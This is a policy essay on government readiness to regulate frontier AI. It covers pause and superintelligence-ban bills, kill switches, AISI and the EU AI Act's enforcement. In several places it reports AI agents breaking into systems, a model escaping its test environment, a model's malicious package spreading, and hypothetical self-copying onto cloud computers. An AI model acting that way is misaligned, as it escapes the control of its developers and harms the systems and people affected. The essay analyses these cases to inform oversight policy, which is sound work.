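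The employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July asked the US government to help build the tools for pacing AI development. Amodei's November follow-up, as IBTimes UK summarises it, calls for risk assessments, testing, auditing and independent evaluators alongside measures to manage the pace of development. It makes practical sense to start with testing and auditing, because an official who can't tell whether a company's safety tests are honest won't be able to tell whether it is keeping to a limit on pace. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that disagreements about the need to pace are often disagreements about how fast AI will improve. People on both sides could still want a government to be able to verify an agreement, as long as building that ability is much less burdensome than the slowdown itself.

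Two bills in Congress would pause AI development while the government builds the capacity to regulate it. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced one on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the other, H.R. 10538, a day later. Under the House bill, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system whose training takes at least 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

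This partly addresses the problem of readiness, since the department would not have to judge any new model before it had the people to do so. But somebody would have to enforce the pause while the department was still hiring. Stopping a huge training run might be manageable, but fine-tuning would be harder to stop because it needs far less computation and anyone who has downloaded a large enough model could do it privately. Legislators could also prolong the pause by refusing to fund the last few posts, or end it early by declaring a half-empty department fully staffed.

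### Prohibition and emergency shutdown

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, had drafted it. The bill would ban AI systems that could seriously damage British security because of their ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities" (quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). Offenders could face large fines or prison, and the government would have to seek a worldwide ban.

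The definition depends on what a system could do to the state, not on its size or design, so a developer couldn't escape the ban by changing those. But prosecutors would have to prove what a system was capable of, preferably before it had acted. The wording might also cover a very good hacking system that few people would call superintelligent.

Most of the practical work would concern "precursors", the resources and inputs that could contribute to superintelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that the bill would require the government to monitor and restrict them. Officials would have to decide which chips, data centres and research projects count, even though researchers disagree about what would lead to superintelligence. If the list is too short, developers can get around it, and if it is too long, officials will have to monitor much of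 the computer industry. The Bloomington mayor's worry about surveillance applies much more strongly here.

The purpose clause in ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* calls for "effective prevention" and "effective monitoring", both of which need funding. Under House of Commons rules, only a minister can propose the resolution that allows a bill to spend significant public money, so a backbencher can't create an inspectorate without the government's help.

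Sobel didn't get that help. On the day he introduced the bill, the government said it wouldn't support a ban but was "exploring" narrower action on national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back the bill, and the government replied that it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The second reading, when MPs first debate the principle of a bill, was set for 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* had predicted that the bill would go little further, and the press doesn't appear to have reported any debate that day. The four guardrails Burnham proposed at the end of the month did not include a ban.

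The two bills in Congress also contain a prohibition, and the House version sets prison terms of up to 20 years for some reckless violations. The enforcing agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as resisting shutdown. It would also "supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence", according to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Bernie Sanders' office. Officials could hardly rely on this last power, because if a system could overpower human institutions, they would probably be too late to destroy it. The ban would therefore have to work at the precursor stage.

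Sobel had earlier proposed an emergency power, usually called a "kill switch", as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Ministers could have ordered a data centre or an AI system to shut down if it threatened lives, essential services or national security. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that data centres would have had to install the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. The exercises are the most useful part of the proposal for readiness, because they would show whether the equipment works and whether the people involved know who gives the order.

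The amendment would also have required ministers to give operators as much notice as possible, so that they could challenge an order in the High Court. Notice protects companies from a careless minister but may delay the order, and Claude Mythos 5's malicious package reached 15 systems within about an hour. The government rejected the kill switch, and Mondaq comments that one can be effective only with international agreement. That seems too strong, because a British order could still stop a system running in a British data centre, though not copies elsewhere.

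### What Britain, the United States and the EU have

Britain can test frontier AI models but lacks the powers needed to regulate them. AISI's testing found that Claude Mythos Preview could take over a simulated company network. But according to the Commons committee, AISI depends on companies' voluntary cooperation and on its own ability to attract talent. The committee listed ten weaknesses in British safeguards, including that the state has no legal right of access to models, doesn't require companies to report incidents or near misses, and can't halt unsafe development.

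Voluntary access means companies decide what AISI sees. A developer can refuse a test, allow only a few days for it, or withhold the version without safeguards, and the government can only complain. On 30 November Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. It may speed up decisions in a crisis, but it doesn't oblige a company to hand over a model.

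In a letter to the prime minister for the same occasion, AISI said it was "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress, but warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The government therefore has a body that can warn it of the danger, but hasn't given that body, or any other, a general power to act on the warning. Lord Tarassenko has proposed amendments in the House of Lords on statutory powers for AISI, as Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports, while the government has so far rejected a single regulator. The same article notes that the department that introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill no longer exists, and that another has taken over the bill. Governments lose time and expertise in reorganisations like this, even when budgets aren't cut.

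AISI's US counterpart has been the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) calls the "U.S. equivalent" the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which seems to be the same body under a new name. It receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, which would put AISI's at about $80 million.

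If an expert costs $400,000 a year in salary and overheads (an invented but plausible figure), the American body's $10 million budget would pay for 25 people, fewer than the 40 or so testers in the calculation above, and leave nothing for computers. AISI could afford 200 on the same assumption, though it also has to pay for research and equipment. Both budgets are small compared with the companies' spending. Anthropic's proposed framework would cover developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, a hundred times the American body's budget.

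Governments have expertise that their budgets don't show. American intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories employ many people who understand cyberattacks and pathogens, and some of them could help test models. But these experts have other work, and someone would have to arrange their access to the models and to computers that can run them. President Trump has also limited what the federal government can require. According to The Standard, his Executive Order 14409 includes measures on national security risks but rules out mandatory licensing before release.

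The European Union has the strongest legal powers of the three. Under its AI Act, developers must notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, test these models for serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office can request documents and evaluate a model itself, and the Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw one. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, but the Union postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI. A developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to release a model. The Commission can evaluate models only as often as its staff and computers allow, and the law doesn't guarantee these resources.

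### Two ways to measure readiness

The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, has tried to measure readiness across countries. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work. Its researchers looked at 24 countries in six areas:

- institutions
- technical safety and evaluation
- verification and compliance
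- monitoring and response
- accountability
- international cooperation and capacity building

They divided these areas into 22 indicators and then into 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. They placed each country in one of five tiers for each indicator and counted the top two tiers as "relatively stable arrangements". They didn't combine the results into a single score or rank the countries.

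Governments did best at setting up institutions, where 51 per cent of the ratings fell in the top two tiers, and worst at accountability, with 27 per cent. They have so far found it easier to write standards than to learn of an accident or stop a product. Sixteen of the 24 countries had relatively stable arrangements for setting standards, but only six had them for incident reporting and five for controlling how companies deploy AI. Seven had them for joint exercises and for sharing information about risks across borders.

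These figures may still overstate governments' readiness, because a high tier can be easy to reach. For laws and policies, a country qualifies for the second tier with one rule on AI and one investigation or regulatory meeting about an AI product. An unpassed bill can count as the rule. For resources, the researchers checked whether a government has published a dedicated budget, not how large it is, so $10 million and $80 million are recorded the same way. On the other hand, the researchers used only public information and recorded "no" when they found no evidence, so they may have missed secret arrangements, which matter a good deal in cybersecurity.

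Some of the questions concern how governments use AI themselves, for example whether they train civil servants in it or keep a register of their own AI applications. Whole indices measure this kind of adoption, and readers can easily mistake a high rank in one for readiness to regulate. A tax office may answer letters efficiently with a chatbot but employ nobody who could tell whether the underlying model can help to build a weapon. Adoption can help a little, since officials who use AI learn what it does, but it can also make a government reluctant to suspend a company whose products run its services.

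Mengesha and colleagues, of Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, start from emergencies. They argue that because nobody can rank AI risks reliably, governments should prepare for more than the most likely disasters. Officials should imagine many different crises and ask what they would have to be able to do in each. For example, they might ask who would notice if an unreleased model copied itself onto rented cloud computers today, which agency would take charge, and what law would let that agency order the computers shut down.

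Their method has three steps:

1. They collect scenarios of four kinds: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Within each kind they vary three features, such as whether somebody intended the harm, to get eight different combinations.
2. They list capabilities, each made up of an action and a target, such as containing a deployed model. For every scenario they ask whether the capability is relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They also rate how well it would work and how much damage it would do to others.
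3. They choose a rule for setting priorities. A cautious government might pick capabilities that help in many scenarios without causing severe side effects, while another might pick only those that could stop a crisis outright.

In their pilot they rated 13 of the 65 capabilities on their list, each at most twice, and judged that a government would need to prepare all but one of them in advance. The gap between what the scenarios called for and what a government could improvise was largest for loss of control, at 62 per cent, and smallest for cyberattacks, at 36 per cent, because agencies already deal with cyberattacks. Coordination within government and with other countries ranked near the top under most of the priority rules. But when they counted only capabilities that could stop a crisis outright, coordination within government fell to 4 per cent of scenarios and containing deployed models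 rose to 32 per cent.

Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. If a government had an independent 90 per cent chance of performing each one properly, it would manage all 12 only 28 per cent of the time. To reach 80 per cent overall, it would need about 98 per cent for each. In practice the chances aren't independent, because a well-run government tends to do many things well. A partial response might also still limit the damage. But filling half of the gaps may provide much less than half of the protection.

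Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their exact figures mean little, because four people rated only a fifth of the list. They also assumed a generally competent government rather than auditing a real one. Their method can show what a government should be able to do, but not whether a particular government, such as Britain's or Brazil's, can do it.

Their criticism of British planning doesn't depend on the pilot. The UK's National Security Risk Assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away and risks less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. The second limit probably doesn't exclude AI, because even the median forecaster's 0.38 per cent chance of extinction by 2100, from the 2022 tournament, works out at roughly 1 in 20,000 a year.

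The two-year limit does more harm, because many preparations take longer than two years. Suppose a danger is five years away, and passing a law and hiring people to enforce it takes three. If officials begin only when the danger comes within the assessment's two-year limit, they begin in year three and finish in year six, a year too late. Whenever the planning horizon is shorter than the time needed to prepare, the government will be late unless something other than the assessment leads it to start earlier.

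Ranking risks by likelihood has misled British planners before. Pandemic influenza topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't allow for a virus that people could spread without symptoms, as they did with COVID-19. The UK now also runs a National Capabilities Assessment, which in 2026 covered 23 kinds of emergency response, whatever the cause of the emergency. Mengesha and colleagues think the assessment is the natural place to prepare for AI emergencies, but no department is responsible for working out what capabilities such an emergency would require.

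The attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in November shows what the first days of such an emergency can be like. The government took some of the department's services offline and concluded from the speed and nature of the attack that the attackers had used AI tools, but by 30 November it still didn't know who they were. Mengesha and colleagues think governments are better prepared for cyberattacks than for any other kind of AI crisis.

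The table compares what each measure needs with what the three governments have. It shows a legal power as present even where the government may lack the staff to use it often.

| Measure | What the government needs | UK | US | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety policies | A law, a penalty and a few people to check compliance | Experts to read them, but no legal duty | Partly, through state laws | Partly, as developers report mainly to the Commission |
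| Confidential reporting | A secure, staffed office that can act on reports | Experts, but no legal duty | State duties, with a small federal body | Yes in law |
| Independent audits | Approved auditors with guaranteed access | No | Illinois only | No routine audits, but the AI Office can evaluate models |
| Mandatory testing before release | Testers, secure computers and early access to models | Testers, but no right of access | Few testers and no general right of access | Developers must test |
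| Licensing | Risk limits, quick decisions and power to refuse a release | No | No, and an executive order rules it out | No, but the Commission can order a withdrawal |
| Coordinated slowdown | Trusted inspectors, monitoring of computation, room in competition law and foreign partners | No | No | Only notification of large models |
| Prohibition of superintelligence | A workable definition, control of precursors, criminal enforcement and foreign partners | No, and the government opposes a ban | No, though two bills propose it | No |

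## Where governments acted early and where they waited

The European Union, several American states, the US federal government and Britain have all tried or promised to regulate advanced AI since 2023, with very different results. Their experience tests premise 4, that governments can carry out the measures asked of them. But a late or abandoned law doesn't prove that a government was unready, because lobbying, trade disputes and elections can also delay or stop a law.

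### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and most of it was supposed to apply within two years. Its longest list of duties covers "high-risk" systems. These include software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets credit, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices and lifts. Suppliers must manage the risks, document how a system works, and show that it meets the requirements before selling it. Few of these systems are frontier models, but the duties are the best test so far of whether a government can put a broad AI law into effect on schedule.

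The timetable depended on several groups finishing their work on time. European standards organisations had to turn general requirements, such as accuracy and robustness, into technical specifications engineers could follow. The Commission originally asked for these by April 2025, but they were late. Each of the 27 member states had to name its enforcement authorities by August 2025. Many missed the deadline, according to Hanane Taidi of the TIC Council, which represents the independent companies that check products for compliance (quoted in Euronews, 2025). She said these companies couldn't get official approval until the national authorities existed.

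In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties. The rules for uses such as recruitment and credit moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Legislators explained in the regulation's preamble (recital 40) that standards, other guidance and the national authorities were late, which would "jeopardise the effective entry into application" of the duties and could make compliance much more expensive. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July, six days before the first duties would have begun.

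The Commission had first proposed that the duties begin once standards or other support tools were available, according to a summary of the proposal on IPEX, a site where EU parliaments share documents. The final law sets fixed dates instead, and The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to count on a further extension. Fixed dates let companies plan, and they prevent anyone from delaying the law by writing standards slowly. But nothing guarantees that the standards will be ready this time. In November 2026, though, the Commission published a draft of one missing piece, a form for assessing a system's effects on fundamental rights, a year before anyone has to use it.

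Some of the delay's effects will be permanent. A system that is already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although the rule is stricter for systems meant for public authorities. A company that starts selling recruitment software in mid-2027 can therefore keep selling the same version to private employers in 2030 without meeting the new requirements. Under the original dates, it would have had to comply from the start.

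Lobbying and trade pressure could also explain the postponement. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause on both the high-risk rules and the separate rules for general-purpose models. The American government was hostile too. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under another digital law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

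The EU's rules on general-purpose models went ahead on schedule. If American pressure had been decisive, the EU would probably have postponed them, since most leading developers are American. The European companies asked for two pauses and got only the one for duties that lacked standards and authorities. This is fairly good evidence that poor preparation determined which duties were delayed. It doesn't explain the rest of the Omnibus, which narrowed the definition of a safety component, weakened a duty to teach staff about AI, and took machinery out of the Act's main system of rules. One reason for those changes was a wish to reduce costs for business.

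The rules for general-purpose models were easier to put into effect because they needed fewer institutions. One body, the Commission's AI Office, supervises all the developers. The developers didn't have to wait for technical standards, because they could follow a voluntary code of practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, Meta refused, and Elon Musk's X signed only the chapter on safety and security. The duties applied for a year before the Commission could fine anyone, so it and the developers had time to prepare.

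The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The Office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside testing, and how they monitor models after release. It sent a separate set of questions to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data and hadn't taken part in informal talks with the Office. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a scientific adviser to support its testing.

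The agents' break-ins were a harder test. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their first incidents before making them public, according to officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies more questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had received incident reports but still lacked an overall picture, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and she said the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. A reporting law can't do much about that problem, because a company can report only what its own monitoring has caught.

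It is also unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Some lawyers argue that it applies only to models already on the market, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the question as open. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they will apply if a model escapes from its test and affects the EU market. He said this had happened with Hugging Face. On this reading, the Commission could punish a developer for failing to contain a dangerous test, but it would have no clear right to check beforehand whether the test was secure. A company may well challenge even this reading in court.

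By early December the Commission had announced no fine against a model developer and no order to restrict or withdraw a model. Virkkunen said that requests for information always come first and that formal investigations could follow. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers, from evaluating models to removing them from the market. The letter also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computation and test results. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026)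 reported that in October the rules on how long the Office has to impose a fine, and on who may see its case files, were still in draft.

Four months is too short a time to call this a failure, since a careful investigation of a large company can take years. The EU has shown that it can question developers and get answers, but not yet that it can detect false answers or make a developer stop.

The Omnibus also banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, just over four months after the Omnibus became law. The harm had already happened many times, and nobody needs a technical standard to recognise it. But the Commission's guidelines were still a draft when the ban began, and enforcement falls partly to the national authorities whose late start helped to delay the high-risk rules. On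 the first day, the Commission used a different law, the Digital Services Act, to question Apple, Google and Meta about such apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Using an existing law with experienced staff was probably quicker than waiting for 27 governments to start enforcing a new one.

### From SB 1047 to the state transparency laws

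California's SB 1047 was the first serious attempt by an American state to regulate frontier AI. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million, and certain expensive modifications of those models. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. They would have needed a written safety plan, a way to shut the model down, and a yearly outside audit, and would have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

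The bill relied mostly on the state's attorney general, who could sue a developer, and on judges, who would have had to decide what reasonable care means for a technology with few settled safety practices. Earlier drafts would have created a new state agency for frontier models. Legislators removed it in August 2024 after objections from industry and left a nine-member board to update the definitions and issue rules on audits. This made the bill cheaper and less threatening to developers. The bill kept the duty of reasonable care, but the state would have had fewer experts to help judge whether a company had met it.

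Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he agreed that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting and wasn't based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. He didn't argue that California lacked the staff to enforce it.

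Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 was that it left out small developers, but that objection applies even more strongly to SB 53, which he signed a year later. SB 53 also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and it reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. It demands less than SB 1047, however, with no duty of reasonable care, shutdown requirement or compulsory audit. Many technology companies and investors, along with several members of Congress, had lobbied against SB 1047, and their opposition may explain the veto better than the threshold does. Newsom may also have thought that the evidence justified a light law but not a heavy one, which would fit the expert report he commissioned.

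In December 2024, less than three months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that seemed to support critics of the threshold. It performed about as well as leading American models on many tests, and in its technical report DeepSeek put the computing cost of the training run at $5.6 million. Some people concluded that SB 1047's $100 million threshold would have been obsolete within months.

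People often reply, correctly, that the $5.6 million leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the price of the chips. But this doesn't defend SB 1047, because the bill also counted only the computing used for training, at market prices, and so would have used a figure close to DeepSeek's.

The better reply is that V3 was also far below the bill's other threshold. The number of operations needed to train a model like this is about six times the number of parameters it uses for each piece of text, multiplied by the number of pieces it learns from. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion pieces of text, so its training took roughly

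6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

about a thirtieth of the 10²⁶ that the bill required. At DeepSeek's price per operation, a run of 10²⁶ would have cost about $170 million and met both conditions. The low cost of V3 therefore came mostly from its being a much smaller training run than those the bill was aimed at.

V3 also hadn't overtaken the models that SB 1047 would have covered. It matched models such as GPT-4o, which were probably below the threshold too. The bill was meant for the next generation of models, and companies kept building larger ones. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, took several times 10²⁶ operations to train. The threshold isn't obsolete, because it still catches the largest new models.

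But over several years, the critics have a stronger case. Researchers at Epoch AI have estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that costs $100 million to train would cost $5.6 million slightly less than three years later. This doesn't matter much if the danger comes mainly from the newest models, but if it comes from a fixed ability, such as helping someone make a pathogen, developers will eventually train a model with that ability while staying below any fixed threshold.

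SB 1047 would have made this hard to correct. From 2027 a state agency could have lowered the threshold for computing operations, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million cost threshold. A model had to meet both, so lowering the first would still have left out a cheap model like V3. DeepSeek exposed a weakness in the bill's design, though it did not make the bill ineffective within months.

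California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and protect whistleblowers. They must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. These incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which is better known for dealing with earthquakes and wildfires. The state could start quickly because the law gives its officials little to decide. They don't approve models or set a limit on risk.

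They do, however, have to decide whether a company has followed its own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its published framework called for. OpenAI replied that the group had misread an ambiguous passage. Only someone who understands both the model and the framework can settle a dispute like this. The state can win at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company subject to all of the law's duties.

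New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing it in December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law. New York kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and created an AI office in its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Developers had to begin registering in November 2026, and the main duties start on 1 January 2027, so the office has had some time to prepare. In 2026, Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315, which adds a requirement for independent audits, the only important duty from SB 1047 that a state has revived.

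The states therefore regulated early only after dropping most of their more ambitious requirements. Unreadiness probably wasn't the main cause, since neither governor objected mainly because of a shortage of staff. But the resulting laws suit states with little expertise, and they leave premise 4 almost untested for anything stricter than disclosure. Congress may override the state laws before anyone learns how well they work.

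### Orders and promises in Washington

The federal government acted even earlier than California, but without passing a new law. The reporting rule in Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. The Department of Commerce was to collect the reports, and its export-control staff proposed detailed rules for quarterly reporting in September 2024. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the department never completed the rules.

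The change of government explains the end of the order better than a lack of readiness does. The Republican Party promised to repeal it in its July 2024 platform, two months before Commerce published its proposal. Slow preparation did make the order easier to abandon, because after almost 15 months there were no routine reports that anyone in government would have missed.

An executive order's value depends heavily on when the president signs it. Suppose an order takes a year to put into practice and a hostile successor would revoke it on taking office. If the president signed it at the start of a four-year term, it would be in use for three years. Biden signed his AI order with less than 15 months left, so on the same assumptions it would have been in use for under three months. If there is an even chance that the successor keeps the order for a full term, the expected period of use rises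 to five years for the early order and a little over two for the late one. A statute is slower to pass but much harder to remove, since both chambers of Congress and usually the president must agree to repeal it.

Executive orders are better at creating institutions than at imposing duties. The AI Safety Institute, which the Department of Commerce set up under Biden, survived the revocation of his order. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI and changed its mission to fit Trump's priorities. Companies still submit models for testing, but CAISI can't require them to. A new president has little reason to dismiss useful experts, but may be willing to cancel a rule that companies dislike.

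By 2026 Trump wanted some oversight of frontier AI, but he still wanted it to be voluntary. In June he signed an order on voluntary testing. On 29 September he and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable.

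The accord may still do some good. A company that has publicly promised an audit will find it embarrassing to skip one, and the Federal Trade Commission might treat a broken promise as deceptive. But the commission's leaders are presidential appointees, so this protection depends partly on the president. The accord also requires little of the government. It has no inspectors to find violations and no regulator to decide how to respond, so its success or failure will be weak evidence about premise 4.

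Executive action can be sensible when Congress won't act, especially for testing and hiring. It is a poor basis for policies that work only if developers expect them to last. A company deciding whether to spend two years building secure test facilities will consider whether the rule is likely to remain in force after the president who made it leaves office.

The politics may be changing. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. From January, they can pass a bill, but Trump can veto it, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

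### Britain's missing bill

In July 2024 Britain's new Labour government used the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for new laws, to say it would seek to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". That November Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the law would make AISI independent and the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding. The bill was modest by the standards of the EU or SB 1047, and it relied on little that the government didn't already have. AISI was already testing models with the main developers' agreement.

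Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*, an opinion piece by the sponsor of a private member's bill on AI, complained in spring 2026 that the UK government had produced neither a bill nor a consultation in some 20 months. The government had promised a draft for the end of 2024 and then a consultation for late 2025. It said it still needed new legislation on frontier AI, copyright and chatbots.

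Meanwhile, AISI grew into one of the most capable public testing bodies in the world. A lack of technical expertise is therefore an unlikely reason for the missing bill, because Britain had better testers than the American states that passed laws. Britain's experience also counts against the common hope that once a government has built the expertise, it will pass a law when one is needed. AISI's success may even have made a law seem less urgent, since companies were giving it access voluntarily.

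Trade and diplomacy better explain the delay. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to align themselves with the Trump administration and feared regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. A fight over whether developers may train models on copyrighted work also made any AI bill harder to pass, because MPs and peers would have tried to add protections for artists and publishers. Andy Burnham later replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, and the new government reorganised the departments involved. That could explain some of the delay in 2026, but the bill was already more than a year late by then.

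The government was unready in one respect, because it hadn't settled what the bill should require. The Tony Blair Institute cited uncertainty about future systems and testing methods as a reason for care. That uncertainty justifies a short bill with powers to update the details, or a consultation of experts, but it doesn't explain why ministers published neither.

On 14 September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Earlier that year, the existing regulators for equality, privacy and online safety had told the committee that AI was changing faster than they could regulate it and that they were short of resources. The equality regulator, the Equality and Human Rights Commission, has had a frozen budget for over a decade, according to Computer Weekly. A comprehensive law would have given bodies like these much more to do.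 A lack of readiness is therefore a plausible reason to delay a law covering every use of AI in Britain, but a weak reason to delay a narrow law about a handful of frontier developers.

At the Labour Party conference in late September 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave a different reason for not legislating. He said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He therefore wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, replied that the minister was overstating the law. Copyright owners may sue a developer who trains on unlicensed material, but that doesn't amount to a ban on training.

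Even if Narayan were right about training in Britain, his argument would not cover AI systems trained or run abroad. People in Britain use models that American companies train in the United States, and agents running abroad can attack British computers. Copyright law does not address either problem. When Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over an image generator, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in the UK.

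The government would prefer to lead through diplomacy. Burnham has said he will use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to work towards a global code on AI. An international agreement could reach developers that a British law can't. But it would still need national laws to bind companies, and Britain would have to pass its own.

Britain therefore shows what can go wrong when a government waits for a warning. It hired testers but did not draft a bill, so it made only one of the two preparations in the earlier model. Warnings came throughout 2026, from AISI's own test of Claude Mythos Preview in April to the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions in November. Yet more than two years after the King's Speech, a developer could still refuse to let AISI test its models.

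## Building government capacity first and restricting later

*Radical Optionality*, an April 2026 essay by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, argues that democratic governments should do almost whatever it takes to prepare to regulate AI, but shouldn't restrict AI companies until the need is clear. Winter and Bullock want governments to build up expertise, information and legal authority together. Britain, by contrast, built a body that can test frontier AI models but didn't give it a right to access them.

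They start from four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that transformative AI will arrive within ten years. They use the term for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, what good or harm will come of it, or how best to govern it.
3. A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will eventually need some government oversight.
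4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't wait until the technology exists.

Winter and Bullock leave others to argue whether transformative AI is coming. They defend the need for oversight by comparing AI with nuclear technology. Many people think governments regulated nuclear power stations too heavily, but hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons. If AI becomes as important to armies as nuclear fission did, governments will step in, even if libertarians object. An unprepared government might then harm the industry without protecting anyone.

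They would hold back on restrictions now because it is uncertain what AI will do. In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to deal with home taping, and the personal computer soon made most of the law obsolete. They think the American government's hands-off approach to the early internet has aged better. The California report on frontier AI drew nearly the opposite lesson from the internet, whose designers left security weaknesses that nobody could later remove. Both lessons can be right, since one concerns a mistake in law and the other a mistake in technology, but together they don't make a general case for waiting.

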